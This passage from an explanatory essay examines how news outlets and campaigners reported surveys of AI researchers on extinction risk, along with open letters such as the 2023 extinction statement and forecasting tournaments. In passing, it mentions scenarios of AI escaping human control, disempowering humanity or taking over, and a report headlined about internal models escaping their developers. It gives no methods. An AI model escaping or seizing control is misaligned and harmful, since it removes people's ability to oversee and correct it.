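The wording "Scientists say there is a 5% chance" has the opposite fault, because it suggests that researchers agreed on the figure. On the 2023 impact question, only about one respondent in five gave an answer from 5% to just under 10%, and the rest gave lower or higher answers.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* is a typical example. It reported that leading AI scientists see a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the version of the question that asked about loss of control had a median answer of 10%. Gizmodo also reported that roughly half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" chance. In fact, 48% of the optimists gave it at least a 5% chance, so the share who gave it a non-zero chance can only have been higher. The article did describe uncertainty as the overwhelming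 feeling among respondents, but the headline did not mention it.

The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* misreported the same 48%. It gave the figure as the share of all participants who saw a 5% chance of extinction or another extremely bad outcome, but that share was 58%. The 48% covered only participants who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, who were naturally less worried than the rest.

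Other outlets reported the right share of respondents but dropped the words "at least". FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) kept them in the headline, but the article said that almost 58% of respondents "said there's a 5% chance". Semafor likewise wrote that a majority thought there was a 5% chance, though it added that researchers disagreed widely about the nature of the risks. Read literally, these sentences mean that most researchers answered 5%, but that majority includes everyone who answered 10%, 20% or 50%. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* got this right, which shows that the accurate wording fits in a headline.

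Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, quoted the question in full, including the part about disempowerment, but called the 5% a "mean" when it was the median. The means were 16.2% for the general version and 14.4% for the 100-year version, so the mean Felton reported was about a third of the real one. Felton also quoted the statement that up to 51.4% of respondents gave "a greater than 10 percent chance", which repeats the paper's own error of writing "greater than" instead of "at least".

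Katja Grace told New Scientist that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was much more telling than the exact percentage. When IT Brew asked her whether 5% was good or bad news, for *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024), she called it "totally bad news". Her point both times was that one would normally expect researchers to rule out such an outcome from a technology they build. New Scientist also quoted Émile Torres, a critic of such forecasts, who warned that surveys of AI experts have a poor track record. Its article therefore included the main reasons for caution, but the headline left them all out.

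Apart from the false impression of unanimity, most of these errors made researchers look less worried than they were. The best-known distortion that made them look more worried involved the previous survey.

### "Half of AI researchers"

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote an essay in the New York Times, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of technology. They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half of the engineers who built it give it a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone. They wrote that over 700 "top academics and researchers" had taken part in a 2022 survey, and that half of those surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment from AI.

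The claim lost some of its detail as it spread. Three weeks later, Stuff's *Hold your AI horses experts warn* (2023) repeated it for South African readers in the essay's own words. Harris's website, as Sundin quotes it, stated that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans will "go extinct from their inability to control AI". This version keeps the cause but leaves out disempowerment. The physicist Max Tegmark (2023) left out both in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an article for Time. He stated twice that half of the field puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% or higher, and compared these researchers to astronomers watching an asteroid approach.

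The statistic comes from the loss-of-control version of the question. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a median answer of 10% for this version, so at least half of those who answered it gave 10% or more. But only 162 people answered it. The "over 700" reported in the New York Times refers to the 738 people who answered any part of the survey.

Sundin says 81 respondents gave at least 10%. The same figure appears in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, a critique of Harris and Raskin's talk by the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who took it from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Since 81 is exactly half of 162, somebody may have halved the total instead of counting. The median of 162 answers is halfway between the 81st and 82nd lowest. If only 81 people had given 10% or more, the 81st lowest answer would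 be below 10%, and the median could equal 10% only if the 82nd were above it. Nobody would then have answered exactly 10%, which is hard to believe of such a round number. If the published median of 10% is exact, the true count was almost certainly 82 or more.

The other questions show how much the claim depended on this one. The counts below are estimates from the published shares.

| Question and year | Answers | Gave 10% or more |
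|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control version, 2022 | 162 | half or slightly more, at least 81 people |
| Impact question, 2022 | 559 | 48%, about 268 people |
| Loss-of-control version, 2023 | 661 | 51%, about 340 people |
| General version, 2023 | 1,321 | 47%, about 620 people |
| 100-year version, 2023 | 655 | 41%, about 270 people |
| Impact question, 2023 | 2,704 | 38%, about 1,020 people |

### What the critics got right and wrong

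Sundin's main complaint is that the question had a "response rate of 4 percent", because AI Impacts contacted 4,271 people and 162 answered it. This is a misunderstanding, because AI Impacts assigned questions at random and most respondents never saw this one. The survey's response rate was 17%.

Random assignment does reduce precision. For a result of 50% from 162 randomly chosen respondents, the usual margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so the true share among all 738 respondents could easily have been 43% or 57%. The critics were right that 162 answers were a weak basis for the claim, but the 2023 survey removed most of this doubt when 51% of 661 people gave at least 10% on the same question.

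Techdirt objects that it is "quite a stretch" to turn 81 people into half of all AI researchers, of whom there are hundreds of thousands. A few hundred people chosen at random can represent a very large population, but the respondents were not a random sample of AI researchers. They had published at one of two machine-learning conferences, and five in six of those invited did not respond. It would have been fair to describe the 81 as "half of the machine-learning researchers who answered". Harari and colleagues described the respondents as "researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", which was not a fair description because AI Impacts had selected people for their publications, not their employers.

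Sundin is also right that the campaigners chose the question with the highest median. In 2022 the general version had a median of 5%, with 149 answers. But the difference between the two versions is smaller than their medians suggest. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, pointed out that different people had answered them, and that the middle of the answers lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. Because people favour round numbers, the median tends to jump from one to the other. In 2023, 47% gave at least 10% on the general version and 51% did on the loss-of-control version, which was enough to make the medians 5% and 10%. A writer who quotes the medians can therefore make the same group of researchers look twice as worried by changing the question.

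Techdirt argued that it was no coincidence that the survey had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. That argument no longer applies, because Grace and colleagues published a paper covering both the 2022 and 2023 surveys in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

The most serious fault in Tegmark's version is that it leaves out "severe disempowerment", and neither critic gives this omission much attention. Some of the respondents who gave 10% may have thought literal extinction very unlikely. Harari and colleagues included disempowerment in their essay, but the plane crash in their analogy kills everyone on board, and readers are likely to remember the analogy.

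On balance, the claim exaggerated and badly labelled a real survey result. An accurate version, based on 559 answers, would have been "Nearly half of the machine-learning researchers who answered a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction." Techdirt asked the New York Times and Time for corrections. Time last modified Tegmark's article in August 2026, and the article still contains both sentences.

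Later campaign material is more careful. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the 48% as a share of respondents and quotes the words "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". But it still describes the survey's 738 participants as conference attendees, although AI Impacts had invited authors, and it does not mention that 559 of them answered this question. It also uses the 2022 figure. Readers in 2026 should have been given the 38% from the 2023 survey, which put the same question to almost five times as many people.

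Sundin uses a parody, "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!", to show how easily the survey could support the opposite claim. In 2022 the average respondent gave a 24% chance to an extremely good outcome and 26% to one that was good on balance, for a total of 50%. Calling both outcomes paradise is unfair in roughly the same way as calling disempowerment extinction.

### A fuller report, with one bad sentence

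Vox reported much more of the distribution when it covered the 2023 results. It said that 58% of respondents put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome, and that between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, put at least 10% on outcomes as bad as extinction. It also noted that a quarter of respondents in 2022 had answered 0%. Few other reports mentioned these answers, though they considerably change the impression the survey gives. A campaigner who wanted to play down the risk could have cited them to claim that one in four AI researchers sees no risk.

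Vox also reported that researchers do not divide neatly into pessimists and optimists, since many who give high probabilities to bad outcomes also give high probabilities to good ones. It said that they disagree about whether to slow AI down, and concluded that they are "radically unsure" what powerful AI will bring, which is close to what the survey answers support.

But early in the article, Vox misinterpreted the 5% median from 2016. It wrote that the half of researchers above the median considered extinction "overwhelmingly likely" and that the other half believed the chance was negligible. A median doesn't show how far the answers are from it. Two people who answer 4% and 6% are in different halves but hardly disagree. The passage turns a single spread of answers into two extreme camps, a picture that Vox rejects a few paragraphs later.

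Vox's defence of the survey is only partly convincing. It argues that three rounds with such similar results make it hard to dismiss the first as a fluke. Repetition does make chance an unlikely explanation, but AI Impacts used much the same method each time, so any bias in that method would have recurred. Vox also doubts that many researchers in 2023 were answering a question they had never considered. They had surely heard of it after a year of headlines, but Field found that most of the people he surveyed had done no more than hear of one of the main arguments for the danger, which suggests that many researchers may have heard of the question without studying it.

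### False balance and false consensus

Critics of journalism use the term false balance for reports that give two positions equal weight when the evidence or the experts strongly favour one. Research on climate coverage did much to make the idea known. For *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff analysed 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it. Climate scientists broadly agreed by then that humans were contributing, so quoting one scientist from each side gave readers a misleading picture of opinion in the field.

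False consensus here means the opposite error, reporting a divided field as if it had one view. (Psychologists use the same term for the tendency to overestimate how many others agree with you.) "Scientists say there is a 5% chance" is a mild example, and "half of AI researchers" becomes an example when a reader takes it to mean that the field as a whole expects disaster.

Coverage of AI can also suffer from false balance, but it is harder to say which side benefits. Suppose a broadcaster invites one researcher who sees no risk and another who thinks catastrophe at least as likely as not. On the 2022 impact question, 25% of respondents put the risk at zero and 9% put it at 50% or more. The remaining two-thirds gave answers in between, so neither guest would represent them. Equal time favours the sceptic if the debate is about whether there is any risk, because three-quarters of respondents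 put it above zero, but it favours the pessimist if the debate is about whether catastrophe is at least an even bet, because about nine in ten put the risk below 50%.

Measuring how common these errors are would require coding a large sample of articles by fixed rules, as the Boykoffs did for climate coverage. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) used paid readers to label passages about AI from 30 years of the New York Times. Optimistic passages consistently outnumbered pessimistic ones, although worries about losing control of AI had grown in the later years. But the study measured mood, not whether reporters had described expert opinion correctly, and its data end before the first ESPAI results appeared. The examples from 2023 and 2024 therefore show that outlets made errors in both directions, but not how often the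 average reader encountered them.

The comparison with climate change has limits, because climate surveys count how many scientists accept a finding. In one of the best known, from 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked earth scientists whether human activity is a significant contributing factor in changing global temperatures. Of the 77 actively publishing climate specialists who answered, 75 said yes. That group is less than half the size of the 162 people Techdirt found unimpressive as a sample, but the result is convincing because the specialists nearly all agreed, and they were judging a claim that they and others could check against temperature records and physical measurements.

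ESPAI's respondents had nothing comparable to check. They were guessing the probability of something that has never happened and would involve machines nobody had built. Sundin writes that an engineer who puts a plane's risk of crashing at 10% knows the design and has the records of earlier flights, whereas asking AI researchers about superintelligence in 2023 was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. This is a good reason to distrust the precision of the estimates, but not a reason to prefer low ones, because the Wright brothers' ignorance would not have made jumbo jets safe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a similar criticism of people who offer such numbers: "They're just giving you their gut feeling."

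In a forum discussion, *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, one participant takes a harsher view and is inclined to read the numbers as "meaning very little", because researchers will give a number when a survey asks for one, even without a settled estimate. Another remark in the discussion supports this suspicion. It says that researchers' public behaviour seems far too calm for a group half of whom see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from their own work. But the answers are not random, since separate groups of researchers gave similar ones in 2022 and 2023. Reporters can use them to show that many researchers are uneasy, but should be wary of treating the difference between 5% and 10% as a finding.

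This makes extinction risk harder to report accurately than climate change. A reporter can correct false balance about global warming with one number, the share of specialists who accept that humans contribute to it. For extinction risk, the size of the worried group depends on the threshold the reporter chooses, so it would be much better to report both the share of respondents who put the risk at 5% or more and the share who put it at 25% or more.

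## What signatures on public statements show

Besides surveys, the usual evidence that experts worry about extinction is a short public statement signed by famous people. The best known is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signers want the world to give priority to preventing extinction from AI, as well as to other dangers that threaten whole societies, and name pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

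The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signers, along with professors at Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, put the number of AI professors who signed at more than 100. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so there is little reason to doubt that the names are genuine.

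### A priority without a probability

The statement is stricter than the ESPAI questions because it mentions only extinction, not disempowerment. It is otherwise looser, since it gives no probability or time limit. If experts did form two camps, one putting the risk at 1% and the other at 20%, everyone in both could have signed, so the list of signatories can't show whether this split exists.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war can be read as a stronger claim than the statement makes. The press release's headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", describes the size of the risk, not its priority. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* went further and said that the signers think AI is as likely to cause extinction as pandemics and nuclear war are. Nobody signed that claim, and even if they had, it would not give a probability of extinction from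 AI, since a person may doubt that either a pandemic or a nuclear war could kill everyone.

The organisers deliberately kept the text short. They explain in the introduction that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement should "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take them seriously. That aim gave them good reason to leave out anything the signers might disagree about, especially a probability of extinction.

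The number of signatures is also hard to interpret, because nobody outside the organisation knows how many people it asked or how many declined. If 100 AI professors signed, that would be two-thirds of those asked if it had approached 150, but only 2% if it had approached 5,000. By contrast, AI Impacts reported that 15% of the researchers it reached answered its 2023 survey.

A list of signatures can't show what share of experts are worried, but a few names are enough to disprove the claim that no serious expert is. This list includes two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks.

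### The missing names

The third, LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign. According to the press release, no leaders from Meta had signed. LeCun wrote on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. Andrew Ng, who did not sign either, listed pandemics, climate change and asteroids as the existential risks that came to mind, and expected AI to be part of the solution. Both were disputing how AI ranks among existential risks, which is what the statement is about. LeCun's refusal fits the very low probability of extinction from AI that he has given elsewhere, but readers could not have inferred that probability from it.

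Other critics objected to how the statement grouped AI with other risks. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI firm Hugging Face, told Vice that it was misleading to put a hypothetical danger alongside climate change and pandemics, which already affect millions of people. The statement does not mention climate change, and *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the site fast.ai, criticized that omission.

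Geoff Schaefer, who was head of responsible AI at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, called such statements "both accurate and overly alarmist" in InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement*. Someone with that view could have signed or declined to sign. He also thought it unhelpful to set people who focus on long-term risks against those who focus on short-term ones. People may not have signed because they care more about short-term risks, dislike the tone, or were never asked, so a missing name doesn't show how likely that person thinks extinction is.

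Some critics doubted that the executives meant what they had signed. Luccioni thought the statement let companies such as OpenAI turn attention away from data consent and from the false information their systems produce. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called the statement "a media stunt" that made the technology look more powerful than it is. According to the fast.ai essay, if the industry leaders believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything to governments.

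They did not, so presumably few of them thought the danger was that close. But that doesn't mean they thought it was negligible. An executive who gives extinction a 10% chance over several decades might keep building because rivals would carry on anyway. Commercial motives are a good reason to give an executive's signature less weight than a professor's, but they do little to explain why more than 100 professors signed.

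### Why people signed the pause letter

Two months before the extinction statement, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter collected over 50,000 signatures in under two months. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked signatories why they had signed, which reporters mostly had not done. For *Why They're Worried*, they emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

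Almost nobody had signed the letter hoping for a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. They signed anyway because they wanted developers to slow down, regulators to act or the public to pay attention. Struckman and Kupiec report that a large majority did not envision the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Most talked about disinformation, fraud, job losses, weapons, and the power of a few companies.

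One signer, the software researcher James Koppel, did worry most about extinction, and opposed building anything more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1% chance of it. His name appears on the letter in the same way as Vardi's, so the signatures don't show which concern led each of them to sign.

The study is small and its sample is skewed, as Struckman and Kupiec say. They wrote it for a course, and they deliberately emailed signers connected with MIT because those addresses were sure to work. About a quarter of the people they contacted replied. The replies show that some prominent signers had other worries, but they are too few and too skewed to estimate what share of the 50,000 signers did.

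The study shows that the letter's wording was a poor guide to the signers' concerns, but not that they thought extinction unlikely. None of the questions on the study's forms asked for a probability of extinction. Vardi told the researchers that "Doomsday is not upon us" but would not say whether it was coming, an answer that fits an estimate of 0.1% as well as one of 10%. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), talked to them in April 2023 about propaganda, careless engineering and systems that pursue the wrong objective. Barto signed the extinction statement a month later.

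### Who speaks for the field

Researchers who study AI's present harms complained instead about who gets heard. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to the pause letter and Hinton's warnings by pointing out that many experts had warned for years about harms that were already happening. They called the newer warnings science fiction dressed up as science.

The journal Nature took the same side in a 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It reported that many AI researchers and ethicists were frustrated by talk of doomsday, and gave two reasons why they might be right. Such talk encourages countries to race to build an all-powerful machine, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also allows "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" to dominate the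 conversation.

In reply, Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, counted the journal among critics who want to set aside the question of existential risk or defer it to the distant future. Brauner and Chan argued that people can discuss present harms and the danger of doomsday together.

It is unfair to call the signers "homogeneous" when the list includes climate scientists and Chinese professors. The complaint has more support as a description of who gets quoted, and some of that support comes from the signers' side. Struckman and Kupiec found that only a few signers of the pause letter, such as Elon Musk and Max Tegmark, had got their opinions to the public, while hundreds of researchers were grouped together as supporters. Those researchers' doubts about the letter went largely unreported, so a few people came to speak for the other signers too.

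Surveys mostly avoid this problem, because Hinton's answer would count once, like anyone else's. But the ethicists' complaint is about attention, so it doesn't support a low estimate of extinction risk.

### What both sides wanted in 2015

*AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 essay by Scott Alexander on his former blog, Slate Star Codex, was an early attempt to show that the disagreement over AI risk was smaller than it looked. Journalists were then writing that outsiders such as Stephen Hawking feared AI while the people who built it did not, and they kept quoting the same few sceptics, usually Ng and LeCun. Alexander answered with a list of distinguished AI researchers who had taken the prospect of superintelligence seriously.

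The list had the usual weakness of counting people who expected machines to overtake humans soon along with people who feared it. It included the roboticist Hans Moravec, who welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs.

Alexander thought that competing lists were misleading, and argued that the two sides hardly disagreed. Sceptics kept saying that human-level AI was nowhere in sight and that banning AI research would be foolish, and the people who worried about AI accepted both points. In his summary, both sides wanted a few bright people to start working on the problem, without panic or bans.

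Alexander's best evidence came from the sceptics. LeCun had said that even a very unlikely and distant danger called for "precautionary measures" and ethics panels. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft thought that even a small chance justified time and effort. This is an early form of the shared-concern reading, and like the 2023 statement, it is based on priorities. Alexander conceded that researchers seriously disagreed about how soon to act, depending on whether they expected AI to improve gradually or in a sudden leap.

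Neither of the two points that everyone accepted in 2015 is common ground any longer. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and "strong public buy-in". The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that the statement described companies as racing to build superintelligence within the coming decade. Around the same time, LeCun was arguing that today's language models were overrated and heading for a dead end.

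Stuart Russell, the first name on Alexander's 2015 list, signed, as did Hinton and Bengio. AI companies have also made public appeals. In June 2026 Anthropic called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta asked for slower development to give safety work time to advance, according to ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026).

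In November 2025, LeCun accused companies of using doubtful studies to win rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download and modify (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*). By the summer of 2026 there were rival open letters, one on the importance of open models and the other asking for control over the pace of AI (Center for AI Safety, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Someone could sign both, but the pace of AI is hard to control once anyone can download the models.

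Only the modest part of Alexander's argument, that work on safety is worth doing, still holds, and the ESPAI majorities for more safety research also support it. His claim that nobody sensible on either side wanted restrictions was a fair description of 2015 but would be badly wrong today.

### A prohibition and an accusation

The 2025 statement supports a particular policy, so signing it commits a person to more than signing the 2023 statement does. The signers did not all interpret that policy the same way. Although the text contains the word "prohibition", Russell said that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

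People could also have signed for different reasons, since the statement mentioned economic upheaval, lost civil liberties and loss of control as well as extinction. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry signed alongside the scientists. The Center for AI Safety later put the total number of signatures above 50,000. That is more than twice the number of authors AI Impacts found at its six publication venues in 2023, so most of the signatures must have come from outside that group. The total is evidence of public support, but almost no evidence of how expert opinion is divided.

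The statement of November 2026 is the clearest example of how little a signature can show about whether the signer believes AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety released it on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, and called it the MisAnthropic Statement. Its signers say the company warns that AI able to build better versions of itself could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of weakening its own safety commitments and lobbying for rules that suit it, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment from The National, which counted at least 80 prominent signers at the launch in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Within days the statement had more than 1,000 signers.

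Tegmark, one of the signers, told The National that Anthropic's leaders publicly warn of systems that could cause human extinction within a decade while racing to build them. But according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), the signers also include Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of accelerationism, the movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker also signed.

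Pinker has long argued against extinction scenarios. In an open letter to Alexander, he wrote that "doomer" scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that each generation of OpenAI's models has been better than the last in every area, and that nobody has given a good reason why improvement should stop just short of human ability.

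Pinker could sign this statement without changing his position, because a person can believe that a company misleads investors about safety without believing that its products will kill everyone. A reporter who added this statement's signers to those of 2023 to show growing alarm about extinction would wrongly count Pinker among the alarmed.

Some people who are alarmed about extinction, perhaps even researchers who put its probability at 50%, may also be missing from the list that Pinker signed. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* reports that safety organisations have criticised Anthropic relatively little, and suggests that they and their researchers fear losing funding or career opportunities because the company's leaders fund much of their field. However, the Center for AI Safety organised the statement, so it has an interest in finding other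 reasons for missing signatures, and some safety researchers may think that Anthropic is the most responsible of the companies.

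## Studies that brought worried and unworried experts together or compared them

In surveys of published researchers, the estimates form a single wide spread, with many in the middle. The best evidence for two camps comes from smaller studies that compared worried and unworried people to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran two of these studies, in 2022 and 2023, and had the two sides debate each other. Field's 2025 survey involved no debate, but compared worried and unworried people's general beliefs about AI.

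### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general. They forecast dozens of events, with deadlines from 2024 to 2100.

Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate teams. In the third stage the institute mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

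Forecasting contests normally pay for accuracy, but the organisers of this 2022 contest could not wait until 2100 to award prizes. They therefore tried paying bonuses for explanations that persuaded other people and for accurate predictions of what the other participants would forecast, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains. They wanted to test whether either skill is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting.

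The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The top two rows are for AI experts and the bottom two for experts on all the subjects. A catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The AI figures come from Big Think's *Will AI kill humanity by 2100?*

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
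| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| A catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

AI experts thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. The institute reports that the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. The experts, who were the more worried group, had a median of 3% for extinction, which does not match the two-camp reading, in which one camp is near 1% and the other near 20%. A reporter would have to use the experts' answer about catastrophe, which most of humanity could survive, to get a figure anywhere near 20%.

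People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from different views of how fragile civilisation is in general.

Big Think notes that forecasts ranged widely and that people also disagreed within each group. The institute recruited at least two of the experts as sceptics the following year, which implies that they put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The narrow confidence intervals around the medians misled readers of the announcement about how much people disagreed. One reader remarked that for superforecasters the upper limit for extinction from any cause was only twice the lower one. Another replied that such an interval shows how precisely the study estimated the median forecast. It can be narrow even when the highest and lowest answers are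 far apart, as long as enough people answered close to the middle.

### Who took part, and why few of them moved

The organisers found participants partly through an open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which asked volunteers to answer questions about their views on existential risk. People willing to spend months arguing about existential risk are unusual, and this was probably truer of the experts, because superforecasters enter forecasting tournaments anyway. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to a comment on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts' 3% estimate is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought in 2022.

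Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence step by step, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already thought, on questions where nobody would ever prove them wrong. In support of the second explanation, they found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

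That last finding is relevant to anyone who relies on a worried expert to describe the state of expert opinion, but it is much less useful for deciding who is right about AI. The institute found that the people who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have predicted well because their own views were common in the group. Most people's guesses about others are influenced by their own views, so where low estimates are common, someone with a low estimate who assumes that others agree will often be correct, without knowing anything more about AI.

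Former participants had simpler explanations for the lack of movement. One recalled that they spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details when it came. Their team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had never had a comment-thread conversation that changed anyone's mind, and had wanted to set up calls. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions.

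Later events gave a partial test of which group forecast better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 short-term questions that could be checked by mid-2025, and finds superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with results on three standard tests of language models, one of them in mathematics. Experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that AI reached, while superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%.

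The superforecasters' forecasts about AI in this tournament were worse than the experts', which weakens the argument that their 0.38% deserves more trust because of their track record. Their estimate of extinction was not necessarily too low, because someone can be wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right that it will not kill everyone. In its next project, the institute examined whether expectations about AI progress explained the difference in fear.

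### Twenty-two people picked because they disagreed

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the selection in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, came from the tournament. All had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. For the concerned group, the institute wanted people likely to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew about AI.

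An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse without recovery, in which the world's population stays below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. This definition is stricter than the ESPAI question. An ESPAI respondent could count AI taking control of the world as severe disempowerment even if billions of people survived and the economy kept growing, but that outcome would not be an existential catastrophe under this definition.

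| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Range, start | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians cannot show whether the field is divided into two camps, because the institute chose people from the two ends and left out the middle. An AI researcher with an estimate of 5%, the ESPAI median, would have been too worried for one group and not worried enough for the other. Since most of the sceptics were superforecasters, the study is also not mainly a comparison between AI experts.

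Even so, the two groups' final estimates nearly overlapped. The most worried sceptic ended at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%. In relative terms, the sceptics disagreed more with one another than with the concerned group. Their highest final estimate was 20,000 times their lowest, while the concerned group's median was about 170 times the sceptics' median.

The debate explains little of the small change in the medians. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six credited the reaction of governments and the public to AI after the release of GPT-4. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because of "a public statement by most of the leading figures". The timing suggests that this was the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, which came out the day before the project ended. If so, a statement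 that newspapers reported as a sign of alarm helped make at least one worried expert less worried. Another participant lowered their estimate without becoming more optimistic, by moving some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not meet the definition of catastrophe.

### Four explanations for the gap

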